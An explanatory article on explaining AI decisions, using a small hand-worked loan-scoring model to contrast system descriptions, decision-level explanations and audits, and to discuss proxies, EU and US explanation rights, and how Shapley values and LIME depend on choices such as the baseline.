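# Explaining an AI system's decisions: what explanations show, and what they leave open about inputs, correctness and social acceptability

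## The questions an explanation can be asked to answer

An explanation of an AI system's decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how the system got from the information it had about a case to its result. Banks, employers and public authorities use such systems to assess loan applicants, job seekers and benefit claimants, who can rarely see for themselves why they got the result they did. A field of research called explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for producing explanations. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope that people who understand a decision can check it and hold someone answerable for it. Whether they can depends on what the explanation is about, and people ask for explanations of several different things.

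Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after a computer program has scored her application. At least five questions arise:

1. What does the system do?
2. Which inputs does it use, and why those?
3. How did it reach this decision?
4. Does it work correctly?
5. Is its use acceptable?

The question of what the system does is about a procedure, which is the same for every applicant and which the bank could describe before anyone applied. The question about inputs is what information the bank collects on each applicant, and why it collects that information and not other information. "How did it reach this decision?" is about one output, the result for this applicant on the day she applied. To assess correctness, somebody has to say what the scores should predict and how much error is tolerable, and then compare the scores with what a large number of borrowers went on to do. To assess acceptability,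 somebody has to judge the system against the law, moral standards and the legitimate interests of the people it affects.

A complete and true answer to one question can leave the others unanswered. The bank might show the applicant every step of the calculation even though the scores are useless for predicting repayment. Or its system might predict repayment very well by using an input the law forbids.

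Which question matters most depends partly on who is asking. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that a system's builders want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, whereas the subject of a decision may care more about whether it treats her fairly and what she could do differently next time. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, find that society tends to demand an explanation only when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, when knowing that it was mistaken would be useful, and when somebody has grounds to suspect a mistake. One of their examples is a lender that turns an applicant down without checking her credit report. A person who asks how the lender reached its decision may therefore really want to know whether the decision was wrong, and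 an explanation of how it was reached may not answer that.

### A small loan model

These differences are easier to check on a model small enough to work out by hand. Let the bank's program compute

Score = 50 + 20·I − 30·M − 10·P − 10·M·P

where I is 1 for an applicant with a high income, M is 1 for one whose record shows a missed payment, and P is 1 for one who lives in a certain postcode. Otherwise each is 0. The bank grants a loan at a score of 45 or more. The last term comes into play only when M and P are both 1, so a missed payment costs an applicant 30 points outside the postcode and 40 inside it. The woman in the example has a low income, a missed payment and an address in the postcode (I = 0, M = 1, P = 1). Her score is 50 − 30 − 10 − 10 = 0, and the bank refuses.

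With three inputs of two values each, there are eight kinds of applicant:

| I (high income) | M (missed payment) | P (postcode) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | loan |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | refusal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refusal |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | loan |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | refusal |

I, M and P are the model's input parameters, the information it receives about a case. Engineers also use "parameter" for the numbers a model learns in training, which here would be 50, 20, 30, 10 and 10. "Weights" is a less ambiguous word for these numbers.

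The formula is the model, the trained function from inputs to outputs. The system is the model together with everything that turns its output into a decision about a person, such as the credit bureau that supplies M, the threshold of 45, the loan officer who may have authority to overrule the score, and the bank's lending rules. If the bank lowers the threshold to 40, two more of the eight kinds of applicant get a loan, but the model does not change.

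Udrea, Fuchs and Peissl (2022) take this wider view in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. They treat AI as a socio-technical system that includes how staff interpret a result and derive a decision from it. They conclude that nobody can infer a system's social effects from its technical specification alone. That seems right for the bank, because nothing in the formula indicates whether a score of 0 leads to a polite letter or to an entry in a database that other lenders consult.

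### Explaining the model and explaining the decision

A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over all its inputs. The loan model's formula and table are both global explanations. A local explanation covers one output or a small group of outputs, so the applicant's would cover only the row with the score of 0. Methods for computing local explanations give each input a share in the score, or name a change in the inputs that would have led to a loan. Neither kind requires the reader to understand the whole model, which is impossible with many models. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a person can take in an entire model only if it is relatively simple, with few inputs and few interactions between them.

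Designers can respond to this limit by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow. By one definition that Mittelstadt reports, a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs, as anyone with the eight-row table can. Alternatively, designers can train a more complex model and then apply a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, either for all cases or for a single case and its near neighbours. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these imitations to approximate models in physics, which experts use safely within a known range but which can mislead a layperson who does not know where that range ends.

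Without its last term, the loan model becomes a simpler formula, 50 + 20·I − 30·M − 10·P, which gives the same decision as the original for all eight kinds of applicant. It also gives the same score for six of them. For the two kinds with both a missed payment and the postcode, its score is 10 points too high, and the woman whom the bank refused is in one of these two groups. Someone who relied on the simpler formula would predict every decision correctly but be wrong about how the model reached hers. The simpler formula lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

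The distinction between general and individual explanations owes much to a legal dispute. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, a number of commentators held that it would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). To support their argument, they classified explanations by what they explain and when they are given. An explanation of system functionality covers the logic, purpose and expected consequences of a system in general. An explanation of a specific decision covers the reasons and circumstances of one case, such as the weight each feature had in it. Either can be given after the decision (ex post), but they argue that only an explanation of functionality can be given before it (ex ante), because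 nobody can know the reasons for a decision that has not been made. In their example of credit scoring, a provider can tell an applicant, before scoring anyone, what types of data it considers and what lenders do with the score. Afterwards, it can also tell her which data counted in her case and how heavily.

Wachter and colleagues allow an exception when the provider uses a simple model and discloses it fully, because people can then in principle predict the rationale for a decision. The bank's formula falls under this exception, since the applicant could have worked out her 0 before applying if the bank had published it. Whether a general description also explains individual decisions therefore depends on how much it contains and whether a person can do the calculation, and less on logic than the argument about timing suggests.

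Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, pressed the objection further in the same year. They thought such rigid separations "miss the point", and proposed judging information by what the person can do with it, such as contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. This objection to settling legal rights by category has some merit, but the two kinds of explanation are still about different things. Nobody can learn anything about an applicant from the formula without her data, or learn how the bank treats anyone else from her score without the formula. The law has since changed, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists requirements of both kinds, including a right under the EU's AI Act to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions.

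Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explaining how an AI system makes decisions in general from explaining a single decision. The first is like explaining how to bake a cake, where one lays out the rules with no particular cake in mind. The second concerns one outcome, and it should allow an observer to tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. In practice, that means answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, or why two similar cases had different results or two different cases had similar ones.

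They again use a bank to illustrate the comparison between cases. A bank may properly rely on income, but people would have less reason to trust it if it relied on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. The loan model does something similar with missed payments, which count against applicants more in one postcode than elsewhere. An observer can find this out by comparing cases. Whether the bank has a good reason for it is a separate question. Selbst and Barocas (2018) warn in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that techniques for making a model understandable may not help anyone judge whether the basis of its decisions is defensible.

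### Three levels of account

One can sort explanations of a system into three levels by how much they cover. This division is for convenience, and most authors divide the subject somewhat differently.

A system description is an account of what a system is for, which inputs it uses and how it works, without reference to any one case. In a one-page description, the bank might say that the program estimates credit risk from income, payment history and postcode, that it adds and subtracts points, and that the bank refuses applications that score under 45. The bank could include the weights or leave them out.

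An application explanation is for people who use a system or are affected by it. It covers what the system is for and how it produced the result in their case. The applicant would learn that the bank scores applications for credit risk, that she scored 0 against a threshold of 45, and what made the model give her that score. This last part is a decision-level explanation, which is the technical core of the application explanation.

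A full audit systematically examines the system against stated criteria. Auditors look at the data, the model, its performance, its effects and the organisation around it. They need material that an applicant never sees, such as a large set of past cases with their outcomes and the bank's records of how it chose its inputs.

The levels match the five questions only loosely. A description can list the inputs without explaining why the bank chose them, and testing the scores against repayment records gives useful evidence of correctness even if nobody audits the rest. But an application explanation, however good, does not replace an audit. Mittelstadt and colleagues state that a local explanation covers the segment of the model that bears on one prediction and provides no evidence that the model overall is trustworthy or acceptable.

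Writers in the field blur these levels. Mittelstadt describes a scheme from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six categories of explanation: the rationale of a decision, responsibility for the system, data, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. Most of these go well beyond how a model reached one result. Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model works or produced an output, and "transparency" for questions about how people design, test and govern the system. Others use "transparency" more loosely. Udrea and colleagues cite a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which invoked transparency, more than any other principle, with meanings that ranged from explainability to communication and disclosure.

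The Austrian report also offers a term that the English-language debate lacks, *Sozialverträglichkeit* (social compatibility), which means roughly how well a system's purpose, effects and use fit with law, moral norms and the legitimate interests of the people it affects. Udrea and colleagues hold that social compatibility requires transparency as well as regulation, independent institutions that can examine complaints, and the participation of affected people in design.

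They favour grading what operators must disclose, and point to a scheme by Krafft and Zweig that sorts systems by how much harm they could do and how easily a person can get a wrong judgement re-examined. In class 0, operators need not disclose anything in advance. In class 1, they must state their quality measures, describe how the system fits into the surrounding decision process, and provide an interface through which outsiders can enter varied data and study the results. Class 2 adds a complete description of the input data and quality figures that others can recompute. Class 3 also requires that experts be able to trace individual decisions, so it allows only explainable learning methods. The scheme therefore requires evidence about performance before it requires explanations of decisions, roughly the reverse of the order in which a refused applicant would ask for them. Class 4 systems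 are too risky to use unless someone can prove a large enough overall benefit, which no explanation of a single decision could do.

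## Descriptions of a system and its inputs

Before she applies, a customer can learn about the bank's lending program only from a general description. A good one covers the system's purpose, its inputs and their sources, the type of model, the threshold, the part that staff play, and the known limits. The bank's might read:

> The program estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a personal loan. It takes income from payslips, missed payments from a credit bureau and the postcode from the application form. A fixed formula turns these into a score, and the bank refuses applications that score under 45. A loan officer may overrule the result. The bank built the formula from records of its past borrowers and has not tested it on people who recently moved to the country.

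A lending program's purpose determines what counts as a mistake, since the program can predict repayment badly and still make the bank money. An applicant who knows the data sources can work out whom to contact about a wrong record. Without knowing the threshold for approval, she can't tell whether a score of 40 is good. The role of staff matters legally because several rights in EU data protection law apply only if no person takes a real part in the decision. The account of the system's known limits depends most on the operator's candour, because a reader can't tell what the operator has left out.

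### Model cards, datasheets and registers

Developers and public authorities publish such descriptions in a few standard forms. One is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It covers the model's type and version, intended uses, training and test data, performance figures, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

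*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, borrows from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. In a dataset's datasheet, its creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it.

A public algorithm register lists the systems that an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020. The UK government has a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part. Entries usually cover each system's purpose and data, human oversight, and risks.

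A model card for the loan formula could be complete without mentioning the threshold or the loan officer, because these are part of the system, not the model. A datasheet would describe the past borrowers whose records the bank used to build the formula, but not the credit bureau's record on this applicant. A register entry does cover the system, but the authority that runs the system writes the entry, and the entry has to be brief. That is a problem for a model like the one Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation, which had more than 300 inputs.

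### Four questions about inputs

People who ask about a system's inputs may want to know any of four things:

- Which inputs does the system use?
- Are the values on record true of this person?
- How much does each input count?
- Why did the designers choose these inputs?

A published list identifies only the inputs a system uses, and only as precisely as its wording allows. "Income" could mean one person's wages or a whole household's, and an applicant cannot tell from the word what the bank counts as low or high.

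The list "income, missed payment, postcode" doesn't show how much each input counts, or even whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose a second bank publishes the same list but computes 40 − 20·I + 30·M + 10·P + 10·M·P, and also grants loans at 45 or more. It would reverse every decision the first bank makes. The woman with a low income, a missed payment and an address in the postcode would score 90 and get the loan.

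One can count how little the list settles. There are eight kinds of applicant and two possible results for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible decision rules. Of these, 38 ignore at least one of the inputs, which leaves 218 that use all three. Exactly 109 of the 218 give the woman a loan and 109 refuse her, because swapping every loan for a refusal and every refusal for a loan turns each rule that accepts her into one that does not. (If scores matter as well as decisions, the number of possible formulas is infinite.)

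If the bank gives a slightly fuller description, adding that a high income never counts against an applicant and that a missed payment or the postcode never counts in her favour, only nine possible rules remain. All nine refuse the woman, because all three facts count against her, but they give different answers for other people. Seven would lend to an applicant with a high income and a missed payment who lives outside the postcode, while the other two, including the bank's own rule, would not. The bank could remove all doubt about its decisions by saying that it lends to anyone without a missed payment who either has a high income or lives outside the postcode, but few real models can be summarised so briefly.

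Even the complete formula does not show whether the input values are true. Suppose the credit bureau has confused the woman with someone else of the same name, and she has never missed a payment. The model still receives M = 1. A decision-level explanation takes that value as given and correctly attributes the 40-point drop in her score, from 40 to 0, to the missed payment. The explanation is faithful to the model but gives her a false account of her situation. Correcting the record would raise her score to 40, which is still below the threshold, so she would then be refused because of her address combined with her low income. The other three kinds of applicant with a missed payment on record are also refused, but the same correction would get each of them the loan.

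Finding an error in an input takes evidence from outside the model, such as the person's bank statements. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, therefore treats information about the data behind a decision as an explanation in its own right. A person who has this information can object that an input was incorrect or irrelevant, or that the organisation ignored something relevant.

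The formula shows that the postcode lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, or by 20 if she has also missed a payment. It does not show the designers' reasons for choosing these inputs. The bank may have found that people in that postcode repay less often, bought the formula from a supplier, or just had the addresses on file.

The formula can, however, show what the bank would need to justify. If the bank dropped the postcode and used 50 + 20·I − 30·M, its decision would change for only one of the eight kinds of applicant, those who live in the postcode and have a low income and no missed payment. To justify using the postcode, the bank would need evidence that these people repay less often than similar people elsewhere, and an argument that this is an acceptable reason to refuse them.

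### Proxies

A bank accused of discrimination might reply that ethnicity is not on its model's list of inputs. That would be true, but the model could still get information about ethnicity from a proxy, which is an input that carries information about another attribute. A postcode is often a proxy for ethnicity because people of different ethnic backgrounds tend to live in different places.

Suppose 300 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. Of the 200 applicants who live in the postcode, 160 belong to the minority, as do 140 of the 800 who live elsewhere. An applicant chosen at random has a 30% chance of belonging to the minority. Learning that she lives in the postcode raises that chance to 80%, and learning that she lives elsewhere lowers it to 17.5%. The model therefore receives evidence about the applicant's ethnicity with every application, although nobody at the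 bank has recorded anyone's ethnicity or intends to use it.

Deleting the postcode may not remove the information either, since income and payment history can also differ between groups. In models with many inputs, several of them can together reveal an attribute that none reveals alone. Being a proxy is also a matter of degree. Almost any useful input carries some information about age, sex or ethnicity, so a bank that had to avoid proxies altogether could hardly use any data. It makes more sense to ask how much information an input carries about a protected attribute and whether the input contributes enough to the prediction to justify its use. The ICO asks designers to watch for "hidden proxies for discriminatory features" and to consider whether the correlations a model has learned are justifiable. (The guidance also uses "proxy" in a second sense, for a measurable stand-in for what the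 designers really want to predict, such as 90 days of arrears in place of failure to repay.)

Measuring how much a postcode reveals about ethnicity requires knowing the ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants. An organisation that never collects this information therefore has trouble showing that its model does not use ethnicity indirectly. EU lawmakers recognised this difficulty in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which allows organisations to process specially protected data, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when other data is not sufficient. A list of inputs cannot show how proxies affect a group's chances of a loan, because it does not contain the results for that group.

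### European data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people who face certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR gives no right to explanation, partly because recital 71, the only passage that mentions an explanation of a decision, is not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point against their view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

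A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her enough information, but the parties still disagreed about what it had to tell her.

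An expert whom a Vienna court appointed thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had processed about her
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information. Together, these items would show which data the company used, what it had recorded about her and how much each factor counted, but not why the company chose those factors.

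The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, in light of the recital and held that the article gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that she should understand how the company used those data. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

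The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell its applicant that no single change would have got her the loan, but that she would have got it if she had not missed a payment and had either a high income or an address outside the postcode. Most people would find this more useful than the formula.

The word "actually" also means that a clear description of some other calculation does not meet the duty. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the real assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

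The Court treated the accuracy of the data separately from the logic of the decision. A person's right to check that her data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

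The right covers only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court read this condition broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it. But the applicant may fall outside the rule if the bank's loan officer weighs each case properly. The 2025 judgment also did not require the company to justify its choice of data or show that its scores predict anything.

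The Court stated that complexity does not release a company from the duty to explain. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that companies can always comply. He argues that post-hoc methods only approximate a complex model, and that the law should therefore restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable ones. Before the ruling, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed European and German law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* and concluded that existing explanation methods did not meet the law's requirements, especially in how correctly they describe the model. The ruling strengthens this criticism, because an explanation that misdescribes the model does not describe the procedure "actually applied".

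### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the bank's program if the program meets its definition of an AI system.

Article 13 requires the provider (the system's developer) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it) to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and human oversight. These instructions describe the system to the bank's staff, but Article 13 gives the applicant no right to them. Fresz and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how much transparency is "sufficient".

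Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the bank's applicant could invoke it even if a loan officer had made the final decision.

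Articles 13 and 86 apply from different dates. The European Union postponed several parts of the Act in the Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without the postponement, it would have applied to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of application did not change, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for this right.

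The right to an explanation therefore took effect before the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant whom the bank refuses today could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the existing list in Annex III. The bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended provisions on dates do not settle which reading is correct.

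Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Read literally, Article 111(2) could let a private bank that keeps its old program unchanged avoid Article 86 even after 2027.

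Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR. That seems plausible for fully automated refusals, but less so for decisions staff make with the help of a score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

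### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they use a computer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may not simply tell her that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The bank could not just say that she scored 0 against a threshold of 45, and would have to name factors such as the missed payment.

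Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender giving reasons for a refusal need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. If it used a scoring system, it must name the factors that lowered the score, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness. The letter must therefore state what caused the refusal but need not justify the decision.

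The commentary also accepts different methods of selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the loan model, the lowest passing score is 50, and the people who get it also have low incomes, so under the first method the bank would not list income as a reason for refusing the woman. If half of all applicants have high incomes, her points for income are 10 below the overall average, and under the second method the bank might list it. Both letters would be lawful and correct, but they would give her different ideas about what to change.

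A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers errors in credit records. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. As in the EU, her right to check whether she missed the payment is separate from her right to know that it counted in the decision.

### The UK regulator's six types of explanation

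For the loan system, the six types of explanation in the ICO guidance might come out as follows:

| Type | What the bank might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | why it refused her, in plain language |
| Responsibility | who built and manages the program, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | which data about her it used and where they came from |
| Fairness | what it does to prevent bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
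| Safety and performance | how it makes sure the scores are accurate and reliable |
| Impact | how it monitors the effects of its decisions on applicants and on society |

The guidance also distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify one result. A process-based data explanation would cover how the bank collected and checked its training data. An outcome-based one would tell the woman that the bank's data about her included a low income, a missed payment and an address in the postcode, and that the credit bureau had supplied the record of the missed payment. The reasons for choosing the postcode as an input belong mainly under fairness, where the ICO asks organisations to show that they have not used "unreasonable or unjustifiable" features.

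The ICO says the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected. To do that, the bank would have to add to the rationale at least some evidence that the scores are accurate and that its use of the postcode is fair. But the guidance does not require an organisation to give everyone all six types of explanation, and lets it choose among them based on its judgement of the context.

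## How explanations of a single decision are computed

The bank could explain the refusal by showing the woman its sum, 50 − 30 − 10 − 10 = 0. But the last 10 points are a penalty for the combination of a missed payment and the postcode, so they can't be attributed to either input alone. Her low income doesn't appear in the sum, although a high income would have added 20 points. To calculate how much each input contributed, someone has to decide how to divide the joint penalty and whom to compare her with.

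The calculation in a larger model is too long to show, so the usual methods work from outside the model. A program sends the model altered versions of the case and records how the output changes. Two of the best-known methods, Shapley values and LIME, produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Another method produces counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

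### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the people who incurred it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to models under the name SHAP and showed that six earlier attribution methods fit the same framework.

To calculate Shapley values for the woman, one needs the model, her inputs and a baseline, which here is another applicant to compare her with. One starts from the baseline applicant's inputs and switches them one at a time to the woman's, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so one goes through every possible order and averages the steps for each input. As a formula, the share of input i is

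φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The score when the inputs in S have the woman's values and the rest have the baseline's is v(S), so the second bracket is the change from switching i once the inputs in S have been switched. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley.

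Let the baseline be an applicant with a high income and no missed payment who lives outside the postcode (I = 1, M = 0, P = 0). Her score is 70. With three inputs there are six orders:

| Order of switching | Income | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, missed payment, postcode | −20 | −30 | −20 |
| income, postcode, missed payment | −20 | −40 | −10 |
| missed payment, income, postcode | −20 | −30 | −20 |
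| missed payment, postcode, income | −20 | −30 | −20 |
| postcode, income, missed payment | −20 | −40 | −10 |
| postcode, missed payment, income | −20 | −40 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−20** | **−35** | **−15** |

The three shares add up to −70, the difference between the baseline's 70 and the woman's 0. The extra 10 points go to either the missed payment or the postcode, whichever comes later, so averaging gives each half.

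Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express an output as a sum with one share per input, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. An input missing from the case gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. This proof accounts for much of the method's appeal.

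But the proof takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi describe several ways to define v, which differ in how they treat the inputs outside S. They argue that these definitions give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

Shapley values also take more computation as the number of inputs grows. The loan model has eight combinations of inputs, and a program can try them all. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations for each person, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of them.

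### The choice of baseline

The woman's Shapley values depend on whom the bank compares her with:

| Baseline | Its score | Income | Missed payment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, no missed payment, outside the postcode | 70 | −20 | −35 | −15 |
| low income, no missed payment, outside the postcode | 50 | 0 | −35 | −15 |
| low income, no missed payment, in the postcode | 40 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
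| high income, missed payment, outside the postcode | 40 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| average over all eight kinds of applicant | 37.5 | −10 | −18.75 | −8.75 |

If the baseline is an applicant from the same postcode with a low income and a clean record, the postcode's share is zero, though the model is unchanged. This is correct, because both women live in the postcode, so it cannot account for any difference between their scores. But someone who reads "postcode: 0" without knowing the baseline could easily conclude that the bank ignores where people live. A suitable baseline can reduce the share of any of the three inputs to zero.

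The mathematics doesn't determine which row to use as the baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. The effect of setting every input to zero depends on how the bank coded its data. In the loan model, it produces an applicant with a low income, but it would produce one with a high income if the bank had used 1 for a low income. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds averages a reasonable baseline for linear models, partly because the attributions then don't depend on the coding, but an average applicant would have a fraction of a missed payment. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) says single baselines are perhaps the easiest to understand, but leaves open which one to use.

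A program can use many baselines drawn from real applicants instead of just one, and average the results, as in the table's last row. Its designer then has to choose whether to draw them from all applicants or only from those who resemble the woman. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the inputs outside S: at random, conditional on the other inputs, or according to the causal relations between inputs.

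Conditional filling can give a share to an input the model never uses. Suppose another bank ignores postcodes and computes the score as 50 − 30·M. Of its 1,000 applicants, 200 live in the postcode, and 120 of them have a missed payment, as do 80 of the 800 who live elsewhere. The average score is 44 overall and 32 in the postcode, and the woman's is 20. Learning her postcode first lowers the expected score from 44 to 32, and learning of the missed payment then lowers it to 20. In the other order, the missed payment accounts for all 24 points and the postcode for none. Averaging the two orders gives conditional Shapley values of −18 for the missed payment and −6 for the postcode. With random filling, they are −24 and 0.

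Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave non-zero shares to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to an input it does not use. The −6 still describes what the postcode reveals about the woman, though not what the formula does with it. Someone who knew only her postcode would have good reason to expect a lower score.

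An explanation also depends on which output it explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explanations of the same model could differ on which input was most important, and even on whether an input counted for or against the outcome, depending on whether they explained a probability, its log-odds or the yes-or-no decision. If the loan model's output is the decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, the shares against the same high-income baseline become −2/3 for the missed payment and −1/6 each for income and postcode. Income and postcode therefore count equally in the decision, although income counts for more in the score.

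### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model near one case with a simpler model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It takes the model, the case, a measure of closeness between cases and a limit on the length of the explanation, and then proceeds as follows:

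1. Describe the case in components a person can understand, such as the presence or absence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image.
2. Make many artificial cases by randomly removing or changing components.
3. Run the model on each artificial case.
4. Weight each one by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the outputs, with close cases counting most, and report its coefficients.

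More formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g, from a family G of simple models, that gives

argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z an artificial case and z′ its description in readable components. The weight πₓ(z) falls as z gets further from the original case x. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near x, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words the surrogate could use. With 5,000 artificial cases, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image classifier.

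The result depends on how quickly the weights fall. Suppose LIME makes its artificial cases by changing the woman's three inputs and keeps all three in the formula. If only her own case and the cases that differ from it in one input count, the surrogate is 60 + 20·I − 40·M − 20·P. It is exact for six of the eight kinds of applicant and 10 points too high for the two with neither a missed payment nor the postcode. If all eight kinds count equally, the surrogate is 52.5 + 20·I − 35·M − 15·P, which is off by 2.5 points for everybody. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between how simple a surrogate is, how large an area it covers and how accurate it is there.

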